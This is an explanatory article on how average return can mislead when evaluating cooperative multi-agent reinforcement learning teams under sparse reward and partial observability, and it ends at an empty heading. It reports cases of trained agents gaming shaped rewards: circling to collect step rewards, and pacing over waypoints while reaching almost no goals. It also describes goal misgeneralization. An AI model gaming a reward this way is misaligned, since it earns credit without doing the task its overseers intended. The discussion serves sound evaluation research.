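# Why average reward can mislead in sparse-reward, partially observable multi-agent environments, and how to test for what it hides

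## What average reward measures in a team that sees only part of its world

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. At each time step, every agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a numerical reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agents finish or time runs out, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and the joint policy is all the agents' policies together.

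Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, sort multi-agent problems by how the agents' rewards are related. In a cooperative problem, every agent receives the same reward. In a competitive problem, one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive problem, each agent has its own reward, and their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Teams in the strict sense face cooperative problems.

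Policies come out of training. A learning method starts with random numbers in a neural network, plays many episodes and adjusts the numbers as it goes. One complete training from one random starting point (a seed) is a training run, and the same method with ten seeds yields ten joint policies, which may behave quite differently from one another. What people loosely call a team's "average reward" is therefore usually a mean of returns taken twice, over evaluation episodes and then over training runs:

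$$\bar G = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} G_{r,e}$$

Here $G_{r,e}$ is the return of the policy from run $r$ in evaluation episode $e$. *MisoDICE* (2025), which is fairly typical, used 32 episodes and four seeds.

Papers use "average reward" differently, though. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) reports "average returns" as means over all 41 evaluations made during training, so a method scores higher if it learns early. *MAGIC* (2026) averages only the last ten evaluation points. For someone choosing between finished teams, the useful average is the mean return of the policies that training produced.

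### Two robots, a key and a door

In a small invented task, two robots search a building with a left and a right wing of ten cells each, joined by a corridor with a door. Each robot sees only the cells next to its own. A key is equally likely to be in either wing. The team gets a reward of 1 if both robots reach the door with the key within 50 steps, and 0 otherwise, so its average return is the share of episodes in which it succeeds.

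Team A sends one robot into each wing. It always finds the key, but in half the episodes the robots fail to meet at the door in time, so its average return is 0.5. Team B sends both robots left. It succeeds whenever the key is there and fails whenever it isn't, so its average return is also 0.5. Anyone deploying one of these teams would want to know that Team A has a timing problem, while Team B never enters half the building.

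### The standard model

The usual formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Notation varies a little between papers. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, write it for a team of $n$ agents as

$$\mathcal{M} = \left\langle S, \{A_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, P, R, \{O_i\}_{i=1}^{n}, O, \gamma \right\rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of states. A state is a full description of the world at one moment: where both robots are, where the key is, who carries it.
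- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, such as moving one cell or picking up the key. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$.
- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ is the transition function, the probability of each next state given the present state and the joint action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier matters to it.
- $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ is the reward, one number for the whole team.
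- $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, here the possible contents of the adjacent cells.
- $O$ is the observation function, which links states to what each agent sees in them.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts.

Each agent acts on its own history of observations and actions, $\tau_t^i$, so its policy is a probability $\pi_i(a_t^i \mid \tau_t^i)$ for each action. "Decentralised" refers to this: no agent can consult the history of another. The objective is the expected discounted return of the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ over an episode of $T$ steps:

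$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid \boldsymbol{\pi}\,\right], \qquad G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_{T-1}$$

Here $R_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, and $G$ is the discounted return of one episode, the sum of its rewards after each is multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step that came before it. $J$ is the average of $G$ over all the ways an episode could go. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.74 at $t = 30$ and as 0.61 at $t = 49$, the last of the 50 steps, so a discounted return favours the faster team. With $\gamma = 1$, every success counts the same and $J$ is the probability of success. The two robots' scores of 0.5 assume $\gamma = 1$.

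The expectation is also taken over starting states, so $J$ depends on both the policy and the environment. If the key were on the left in 80% of episodes, Team B would score 0.8 with the same policy, while Team A would still score 0.5, provided its timing is equally poor on both sides.

There is a decent case for ranking teams by $J$. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that with a single agent, one solution is better than another if it collects more reward, and that multi-agent problems generally lack a single value to maximise unless they are fully cooperative. In a Dec-POMDP, $J$ is the goal by definition. However, $J$ does not describe the policy that earned it, because it reduces every agent's rule for acting after every possible history to one number.

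Average reward also has no natural reference point. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete in general, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case. The best achievable return is therefore unknown except in small or specially built tasks, and a published table mostly shows that one method's estimate of $J$ was higher than another's.

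### Sparse and shaped reward

A sparse reward gives agents points only for finishing the task, so it is zero at almost every step, as with the robots' single point at the door. A shaped reward also gives points for progress. The best-known example is the StarCraft benchmark SMAC. As *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes it, the team earns reward in proportion to the damage it deals, plus 10 points for each enemy it defeats and 200 for victory, all scaled so that the maximum return is 20. A team that kills five of six enemies and then loses still earns 50 points for the kills, plus its points for damage, before scaling.

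Shaping makes learning easier because an untrained team that would almost never finish the task by accident can still stumble on a partial reward. It also changes what the return measures. Suppose the robots' designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for picking up the key. Team A picks it up every time and now averages 0.6. Team B picks it up in half the episodes and averages 0.55. The averages now differ, but the gap is just half the bonus the designer chose, and a difference of 0.05 does little to reveal that one team ignores the right wing.

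Sparse reward gives both the evaluator and the learning method less information, and the shortage is worse for a team than for a single agent. Du and colleagues explain that this is because a team's only feedback is one shared number, which doesn't show which agent acted well and which acted badly. People who test teams face this credit-assignment problem too. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) count an episode as a failure when its return falls below a threshold, but they concede that this criterion cannot separate incompatible choices between agents from one agent simply playing badly.

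### What hidden state asks of a team

A robot standing in the corridor sees the same adjacent cells before and after it has searched the left wing. If its policy depends only on the current observation, it has to treat the two situations alike. This is why the model includes the history $\tau_t^i$, and why many methods use recurrent neural networks, which carry a summary of the past from one step to the next. Tessera and colleagues write that an agent should, in principle, maintain a "multiagent belief", a probability for every combination of world state and teammates' policies or histories. Computing this belief exactly is usually infeasible, so the recurrent network serves as a learned approximation.

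What a teammate has seen also matters. Suppose Team A's right-hand robot has searched all ten of its cells and found nothing. The key must then be on the left, where the other robot is searching, so the sensible move is to go to the door and wait. The robot can decide this without having seen the key, but it must remember its own search and make a correct assumption about its teammate's policy. If the assumption is wrong, it waits at the door in vain.

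Tessera and colleagues note that the hidden part of the state may not affect the reward, or may be redundant given what the agent already sees. A team's success in an environment labelled "partially observable" therefore does not show that the team remembered or inferred anything.

### The methods and the test environments

Some of the learning methods that recur in this literature learn Q-values. A Q-value estimates the return that follows if an agent takes a given action now and the best available actions afterwards. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent learns Q-values from its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. QMIX trains the agents' Q-values jointly. A mixing network combines them into one value for the team, constrained so that each agent's own best action is also its part in the best joint action.

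The other methods adjust the policy directly. Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) does this separately for each agent and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds a critic, a second network that estimates how good the current situation is and may use the full state during training. In the multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient method (MADDPG), each critic takes the observations and actions of all the agents as input. QMIX, MAPPO and MADDPG use centralised training with decentralised execution, which means that the extra information is available while the agents learn, and each agent acts alone afterwards.

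The test environments are mostly small games. Papoudakis and colleagues released two of them, Level-Based Foraging and Robotic Warehouse, to study coordination under sparse reward.

| Environment | Task | Reward | What an agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (LBF) | Agents collect food on a grid; a pickup works only if the levels of the agents attempting it add up to the food's level or more | Sparse, for collecting food | The whole grid or part of it, depending on the settings |
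| Robotic Warehouse (RWARE) | Robots carry requested shelves to workstations and back | Very sparse, only for a complete delivery | A 3×3 window |
| Particle environments (MPE) | Points move in a plane; in the Spread task, N agents cover N landmarks without colliding | Dense | Usually everything; in Speaker-Listener only the speaker sees the goal |
| StarCraft (SMAC) | Each agent commands one unit in a battle against scripted enemies | Dense, shaped | Units within a fixed radius |
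| Overcooked | Cooks in a tight kitchen fill a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it | Sparse, for deliveries | Depends on the version |
| Hanabi | Card players build ordered stacks and may give a limited number of hints | Points for correctly played cards | Every hand except its own |
| Commons Harvest | Agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly the fewer remain nearby | Individual, for apples eaten | A window around the agent |

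Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, show why foraging is a hard test of teamwork. On a large grid, the agents first have to explore together to find the food and then eat it at the same moment. Unlike the other environments, Commons Harvest gives each agent a separate reward, so it is not a Dec-POMDP.

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) reports that SMAC's developers later found that agents could solve the benchmark by memorising time steps alone, because the game is deterministic. Its successor, SMACv2, generates scenarios procedurally so that agents have to condition their actions on what they observe, as *HLSMAC* (2025) explains. A high win rate on the original maps could therefore come from policies that did not use their observations, even though researchers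 had adopted SMAC partly for its partial observability.

### How far the single number has dominated

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) has the best count of which metrics researchers report, though it is now several years old. It covers 75 papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022. Of these, 50% reported win rate, 31.3% reported return and 14.6% reported reward. The last two categories overlap because papers often write "reward" for the sum over an episode. Win rate is also an average return, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. For 19 of the 29 environments in the survey, the papers used only one type of metric.

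Gorsane and colleagues were concerned chiefly with missing estimates of uncertainty and researchers' freedom to pick favourable maps. Under their proposed protocol, researchers would always report returns, along with any metric specific to the environment, such as win rate. This would make the averages far more trustworthy, but it doesn't require researchers to measure how a team achieved them.

Singh and colleagues added 29 papers from April to December 2022 to the survey. They tracked algorithms, environments and the reporting of uncertainty, but gave no new breakdown by metric. Cardei and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still cite the 2022 count when they argue that aggregate outcomes dominate, so the current share is uncertain. Individual papers suggest that researchers still rely on aggregate outcomes. *MisoDICE* presents returns and win rates as the field's standard metrics, and *MAGIC*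 uses team return as its main measure on the particle environments and win rate on SMAC.

Objections to relying on reward alone come largely from people who build environments. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) objects that researchers call a task cooperative whenever the agents share a reward. It also objects that they measure cooperation by task reward, which it considers an unreliable proxy, even in Overcooked kitchens where a counter separates the cooks from the tools they need. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of mixed-motive games, adds a count to each game because behaviour "cannot be fully captured by the return alone". In a game about a polluted river, it counts the water tiles that agents clean. For Commons Harvest, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports the average time step at which agents eat apples, where a higher value means that they leave some for later. The textbook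 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that a strong evaluation should report more than team return.

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) stores 16 values per game by default and up to 11,192 on request, most of which record who did what to whom. But in the two-robot example, recording the share of episodes in which a robot enters the right wing would be enough to tell Team A from Team B.

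## Why different policies can have the same average return

The tie between Teams A and B at 0.5 reflects a general property of sparse rewards. An expected return is a weighted sum of how often events occur, and a sparse reward sets nearly all of the weights to zero.

### Return as a weighted count

Take one state $s$ and one joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and ask how often a team with joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ can expect to be in that state and take that action during an episode, if a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit:

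$$d_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t = s,\ \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a} \mid \boldsymbol{\pi})$$

This number is the occupancy of the pair. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) uses the same idea for several agents, with joint actions in place of one agent's actions. The expected reward at step $t$ is each possible reward times its probability, so the expected return is

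$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \sum_{s,\mathbf{a}} \Pr(s_t = s,\ \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a} \mid \boldsymbol{\pi})\, R(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{s,\mathbf{a}} R(s,\mathbf{a})\, d_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}(s,\mathbf{a})$$

The second step only swaps the order of the two sums. It doesn't depend on how the agents choose their actions, so it holds for agents with memory and a partial view. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the general version for policies that act on their whole history.

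In the two-robot example, the robots and the key can each be in any of 20 cells, which gives 8,000 arrangements before anyone picks up the key. $R$ is zero in all of them. It is nonzero only for pairs in which both robots reach the door with the key. If two policies have equal return, that gives only one equation constraining how often they reach those pairs.

The building still constrains the rest of the behaviour, since a robot can't reach the fifth cell of a wing without passing through the fourth. For a fully observed problem with finitely many states, *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the achievable occupancies as a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Partial observability complicates the shape, because an agent without memory must act the same way in states that look the same to it. In either case, the occupancies that give a particular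 return form one slice of the achievable set, and many policies usually fall within that slice.

With a dense reward, the average return also places only one constraint on behaviour, but almost every state carries some reward, so almost any change in behaviour changes the total and different policies tie exactly only by coincidence. With a sparse reward, two teams can search, wait and collide differently and still tie, as long as they finish equally often. Close ties are also common among trained policies. In Cardei and colleagues' experiments, 121 of 276 comparisons had mean returns within 1%, some with several-fold differences in how often agents chose the same task.

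Even policies with identical occupancies can behave differently. Laroche and colleagues give a minimal example with one state and two actions, "stay" and "stop". One policy stays nine times and then stops, so every episode lasts ten steps. Another has no memory and stops with probability 0.1 at each step. With $\gamma = 1$, both stay nine times and stop once on average, so their occupancies are identical and they tie under any reward. Yet 12% of the second policy's episodes last more than 20 steps, which is a large difference for a teammate waiting at a door.

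### States the team never visits

If a team never reaches a state, the occupancy there is zero and the policy's rule for that state has no effect on $J$. For example, two versions of Team B could differ only in whether a robot placed in the right wing would search it properly or stand still. Neither version ever sends a robot there, so both produce the same episodes and the same return. No amount of recorded data can distinguish them, so an evaluator has to put a robot in the right wing and watch what it does.

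*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines off-policy states as those that an agent could encounter but doesn't when it follows its own policy. A few random actions, a blocked corridor, a faulty sensor or an unfamiliar teammate can put the agent in such a state.

How poorly a trained agent performs in such states depends on the task. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained ten agents with each of several algorithms to control simulated robots, then started each agent from the middle of another agent's successful episodes. On a humanoid body, agents trained with PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests and in 81.6% of tests that began in states other PPO agents had reached. The agents that had produced those states nearly always continued safely, so the states themselves weren't the problem. Each agent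 had learned to balance in its own posture and couldn't recover from another agent's. On a four-legged body, which is much harder to tip over, the failure rate in the same test was only 3.5%.

These were single agents in an unchanged environment, so the results aren't direct evidence about teams. But the argument from zero occupancy also applies to teams, and a team has more ways to end up somewhere new, since any one member can take the others there.

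### Why the spread of returns adds nothing to a success rate

When the mean of graded returns is misleading, it helps to report their spread as well. In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) imagine two breakfast robots with the same expected return. One cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, while the other cooks a decent breakfast every day. Flageat and colleagues recommend scoring a policy by its mean minus $\alpha$ times its spread, where the user chooses $\alpha$.

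The mean of a graded return can even be far from the usual outcomes. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent starts with 100 and bets everything it has on each coin toss, gaining 50% or losing 40%. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, which is more than the agent started with, but three of the four results are losses.

None of this helps with a return that is either 1 or 0. If a team succeeds with probability $p$, its return is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, and that is the entire distribution. Because $G^2 = G$ when $G$ can only be 0 or 1, the variance follows from the mean:

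$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - \mathbb{E}[G]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Both robot teams' returns have a variance of 0.25. Their medians, other quantiles and averages over the worst tenth of episodes are also equal, because they depend only on $p$.

Using the spread anyway can mislead. Flageat and colleagues measure it by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of a return from the median return. For a team that succeeds in 60% of episodes, the median return is 1 and more than half the episodes have exactly that return, so the deviation is 0 and the team looks perfectly reproducible. Penalizing the standard deviation instead can rank a team that sometimes succeeds below one that never does. With $\alpha = 1$, a team that succeeds once in ten episodes scores $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, while a team that never succeeds scores 0.

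The argument applies to one undiscounted success per episode. In Robotic Warehouse or Overcooked, a team can make several deliveries, its return is a count, and the spread carries information again. The argument also applies only to episodes pooled together. Splitting them is another matter:

| | Key on the left | Key on the right | Half and half | Key always on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
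| Team B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the key is always on the right, Team A still averages 0.5, but Team B falls to 0. Splitting the returns by key position also shows where each team's variance of 0.25 comes from. Team B's return depends entirely on the key's position, so all of its variance is between the two positions. Team A's variance is all within them, because the key's position doesn't affect its chance of success. Splitting by training run can be just as informative, since a pooled average of 0.5 may come from ten policies that each succeed about half the time, or from five that always succeed and five that always fail.

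### What discounting trades away

Discounting can also give different policies the same average return. A single reward of 1 at step $t$ contributes $\gamma^t$ to the return, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a team that always finishes at $t = 20$ has a return of $0.99^{20} = 0.818$. A second team finishes at $t = 10$ in 90.4% of episodes and fails in the rest. Its return is $0.99^{10}$ when it finishes, so its average return is also $0.904 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.818$.

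A team that finishes $k$ steps sooner needs a success rate of only $\gamma^k$ to match the average return of a team that always succeeds. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each step saved offsets roughly one percentage point of failure. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each step offsets much more, so a team that finishes ten steps sooner can fail 40% of the time and still tie.

If every minute of delay costs money, then $\gamma$ describes the task and the two teams may be equally good. More often, someone chose $\gamma$ to make learning stable. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) advises treating such a discount as part of the agent and measuring performance by the undiscounted return. By that measure, the two teams above score 1 and 0.904, so they no longer tie.

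Undiscounted return has the opposite weakness, since it ignores speed altogether up to the time limit. The easy solution is to report two numbers, the success rate and the time to finish in successful episodes. (The spread would also separate these two teams, because a discounted return is no longer just 0 or 1. The first team's standard deviation is 0 and the second's is about 0.27. But a standard deviation of 0.27 is a roundabout way of learning that a team fails one time in ten.)

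### When shaped return rises and the task stays undone

Shaping gives weight to events that had none, which can be worse than a tie because a team that hardly ever finishes can get a high return. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write shaped rewards for single agents in grid worlds. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

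To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues flag a policy if its mean shaped return is above 0.5 while its success rate is below 0.2. Twenty-six steps forward, rewarded at 0.02 each, are enough to pass the first threshold.

They call the rule a heuristic, and it was unreliable in their own tests. When they removed it from their pipeline, success on another key-and-door task rose from 71% to 100%, apparently because the rule had been wrongly flagging reward functions that worked. That comparison used only three seeds. On locomotion tasks, which have no success signal, the rule fired every time because the recorded success rate was always zero and the returns ran into the thousands. The threshold of 0.5 is also meaningful only relative to the reward's scale. An evaluator who uses the rule for a team should reset both numbers for the task and treat a flag as a reason to watch some episodes.

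Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, study a multi-agent case. Agents must walk to assigned goals on a crowded grid, seeing only their surroundings, and they get a new goal each time they arrive. An agent receives a reward of 0.01 whenever it steps onto a waypoint on its planned path, so it can keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth over the same waypoint. Their method, ARMS, learns a denser signal from this reward and trains the agents on that signal instead. With 16 agents trained by IPPO, it raised the cumulative environment reward to about 2,156, compared with 1,213 without shaping.

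Those agents reached almost no goals. At the low exploration setting used for these runs, throughput was 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal every two 256-step episodes for all 16 agents together. When Abboud and Gal made the agents explore more during training, throughput rose to 0.031, or about eight goals per episode, though the standard deviation exceeded the mean. They report throughput only for ARMS, so their figures don't show whether the teams with less reward reached more goals. The case does show that a team can have the highest return in a comparison while barely doing the task. The totals of 2,156 and 1,213 count only the environment's own reward, so keeping the learned signal out of the score did not expose the problem.

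One kind of shaping is safe in this respect. Potential-based shaping, which Abboud and Gal use as a baseline, assigns every state a score $\Phi(s)$ and pays $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential $\Phi$ to zero wherever an episode ends, every policy's discounted return shifts by the same amount, which depends only on the starting states, so the policies' ranking doesn't change. Most shaped rewards, including SMAC's reward for damage, aren't potential-based in this way. Results that use them should include the success rate as well as the return.

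### Is the test distribution to blame?

A defender of averages could reasonably reply that much of this is the fault of the test distribution, not the average. Team B collapsed because the key was on the left in half the test episodes, which never happens in the real building. On this view, if both teams were tested on episodes drawn from the same distribution as deployment, with a reward for what the owner wants, the mean return would rank them correctly.

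The reply has a basis in the reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions a person's goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. If a person's goals meet those conditions, average return is the right criterion for some choice of reward.

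I think of the unvisited states as the reply's best case, even though they first look like a problem for it.

If a corridor will sometimes be blocked in deployment, the test should include blocked corridors, which makes the occupancy of those states nonzero.

Average return weights each condition by how often it occurs, so the ranking of two teams can depend on those frequencies. Team B has a higher average return than Team A when the key is on the left in more than half of the episodes, so an owner who knows only that the share is between 40% and 60% cannot rank them by average return. Average return can also hide failures in rare conditions. If a condition occurs in 1% of episodes, always failing in it lowers a team's average return by at most 0.01, and a 32-episode test has a 72% chance of not including that condition.

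Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that it takes at least $1/\epsilon$ episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$. After 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They trained a model on earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting positions were risky, and found failures with roughly 3,100 times fewer episodes by testing those positions more often. To get an unbiased failure rate from these tests, they reweight the results by how often each starting position really occurs, which the designer of a simulator knows but someone sending robots into unfamiliar buildings usually doesn't.

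Average return can also hide which goal a policy has learned to pursue when the situations that distinguish the goals are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that heads for the corner does nearly as well on average as one that heads for the cheese. They prove that if returns lie between 0 and 1, and the layouts that separate the two goals make up no more than a share $\epsilon$ of training, then some policy within $\epsilon$ of the best average return pursues the wrong goal. The theorem does not establish that training will find such a policy, but in their grid-world experiments, training to maximize average return sometimes did.

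Their remedy, minimax regret, does not weight layouts by how often they occur. A policy's regret in a layout is the best achievable expected return there minus the policy's own, and minimax regret prefers the policy whose worst regret is smallest. Suppose a perfect team could score 1 wherever the key is. Team A's regret is then 0.5 on both sides, while Team B's is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so minimax regret prefers Team A however often the key is on the right. This improves on the plain average, but it still requires a list of the layouts that matter, a trustworthy reward in each, and the best achievable return, which is generally unknown in a Dec-POMDP.

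Even with better weights, different policies can have the same average return. Changing the test distribution changes the occupancies, but equal return is still a single equation that different policies can satisfy. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five language models on maths problems, each on a different level of difficulty, and tested every model on all five levels. The average scores were nearly identical, although models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones and models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones.

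The robots can tie in the same way. Suppose Team C, like Team A, sends one robot into each wing. Its robots always meet at the door in time, but each searches only five of its ten cells. If the key is equally likely to be in any cell, Team C scores 0.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right, which ties it with Team A on average score, score by wing and worst regret by wing. Splitting the scores by cell would separate the teams, if an evaluator thought to do it, but it would show only that Team A's failures don't depend on where the key is. A record of which cells each robot entered and when it reached the door would show that Team C leaves half the building unsearched and that Team A's robots arrive too late.

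## Checking that two policies really have the same return

The robots' scores of 0.5 were exact because the example defined them. A real evaluator has only estimates, and two estimates can agree by luck even when one team is better. A difference in how the teams search or divide their work may then be why that team is better, so the evaluator should establish that the teams are tied before trying to explain the tie.

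### Episodes, layouts and training runs

An average return usually pools many episodes, several layouts (maps or starting positions) and several training runs. Averaging over episodes hides how much one policy's results vary in the same situation, as when Team A's robots sometimes meet in time and sometimes don't.

Averaging over layouts hides places where a policy always fails, such as Team B's right wing. It also makes the result depend on which layouts the evaluator picked. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC experiments, which had five runs per method on 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN, a simpler method that adds the agents' Q-values together. On a plausible subset of six maps, the two performed equally well and VDN seemed to learn faster. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) finds the same problem with single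 agents playing Atari games, where the ranking of two well-known methods depends on the choice of games, and recommends analysing each game separately.

Averaging over training runs hides runs that failed. *RE-0* (2026) trains robot agents that act by writing code. On one task, the untrained model succeeded in 34 of 50 episodes, and three training runs of the same recipe succeeded in 50, 33 and 33. The mean of 38.7 looks like a modest improvement, but one run succeeded in every episode and the other two did no better than the untrained model.

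Some designs mix these sources of variation. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) uses ten seeds, each of which fixes both the obstacle layout and the random numbers used in training. Comparing methods on the same seed is efficient, but a poor score could come from a hard layout or an unlucky training run. Testing every trained policy on every layout would separate the two.

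The number after a ± sign can also measure different kinds of variation. Most of the standard deviations in *FARL* (2026), a paper on automating the design of reinforcement-learning systems, describe differences between training runs, but one entry of 0.00 ± 0.00 describes 20 failed episodes of a single trained policy. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture, according to the checklist reproduced in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In Gorsane and colleagues' survey, a third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty.

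### What 32 episodes can show

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For a success rate $\hat p$ measured over $n$ independent episodes, the usual approximation is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If a team succeeds in about half of 32 episodes, the most common number of episodes in Gorsane and colleagues' survey, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.17, so its true success rate could be as low as a third or as high as two thirds. With 20 episodes, the interval is ±0.22.

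Comparing two such teams is even harder because both estimates are uncertain. With 32 episodes each, the interval for the difference is about ±0.25. If the true success rates were 0.5 and 0.7, a standard test would miss the difference more often than not.

The approximation also breaks down when the success rate is near 0 or 1. After 20 failures in 20 attempts, it gives an interval of zero width, as if success were impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0 to 16%.

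A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two policies have the same return. In *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2023) mark every method whose score does not differ significantly from the best one. On a hard StarCraft map, their own method had an average win rate of 0.45 and a rival called MAVEN had 0.29, but they still marked MAVEN because five runs per method were too few to rule out chance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn against treating such a result as evidence of no effect and recommend reporting intervals instead of significance tests.

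### Testing for a tie

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin $\delta$, the largest difference in success that would not matter, and then assumes that the policies differ by at least that much until the data show otherwise. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that Team A is worse by $\delta$ or more and one against the possibility that it is better by $\delta$ or more. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$:

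$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B) \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n}}$$

If the interval lies entirely outside the margin, the policies' returns differ by an amount that matters. If it crosses the edge of the margin, the evaluator can't yet tell whether the difference matters and needs more episodes.

With both success rates at 0.5, the square root is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For a margin of 0.02, $n$ must be at least $0.5 \times (1.645/0.02)^2$, or about 3,400 episodes per policy. Even that is enough only if the observed difference happens to be exactly zero. For a good chance of passing, the evaluator needs about three times as many:

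| Margin | Fewest episodes per policy that could pass | Episodes per policy for an 80% chance of passing if the policies truly tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 140 | 430 |
| 0.05 | 540 | 1,700 |
| 0.02 | 3,400 | 10,700 |

The margin should come from the task. An owner who would accept one extra failure in 50 missions can use 0.02. The evaluator must set the margin before anyone sees the results, because otherwise they could widen it until the test passes. A looser rule, such as the 1% difference in observed means that Cardei and colleagues use, is good for finding candidates but doesn't establish how close the true means are.

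Running both policies on the same layouts with the same random events can reduce the number of episodes needed. If the two policies get the same result in 80% of shared episodes, the minimum number of episodes for a margin of 0.02 falls from 3,400 to about 1,350. This would not help with Teams A and B, because they get the same result only half the time, no more often than two unrelated policies would.

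Two policies can have a statistically significant difference in performance and still pass an equivalence test. Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025), in *CAMAR*, compare agents that must reach their goals in mazes without colliding. Agents trained with MAPPO had a success rate of 0.568 ± 0.004, and agents that also received sample paths from a planner had 0.556 ± 0.001. If we take those intervals at face value, the difference is between about 0.008 and 0.016, which excludes zero but falls within an equivalence margin of 0.02. The agents with the planner were also about 11% quicker by the benchmark's measure of travel time, a difference that success rates don't measure.

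Those narrow intervals probably reflect the thousands of test episodes more than the three training runs per map. They support a tie between the policies Pshenitsyn and colleagues trained, but they are much weaker evidence that the two methods would tie if trained again.

### Why a claim about a method needs training runs

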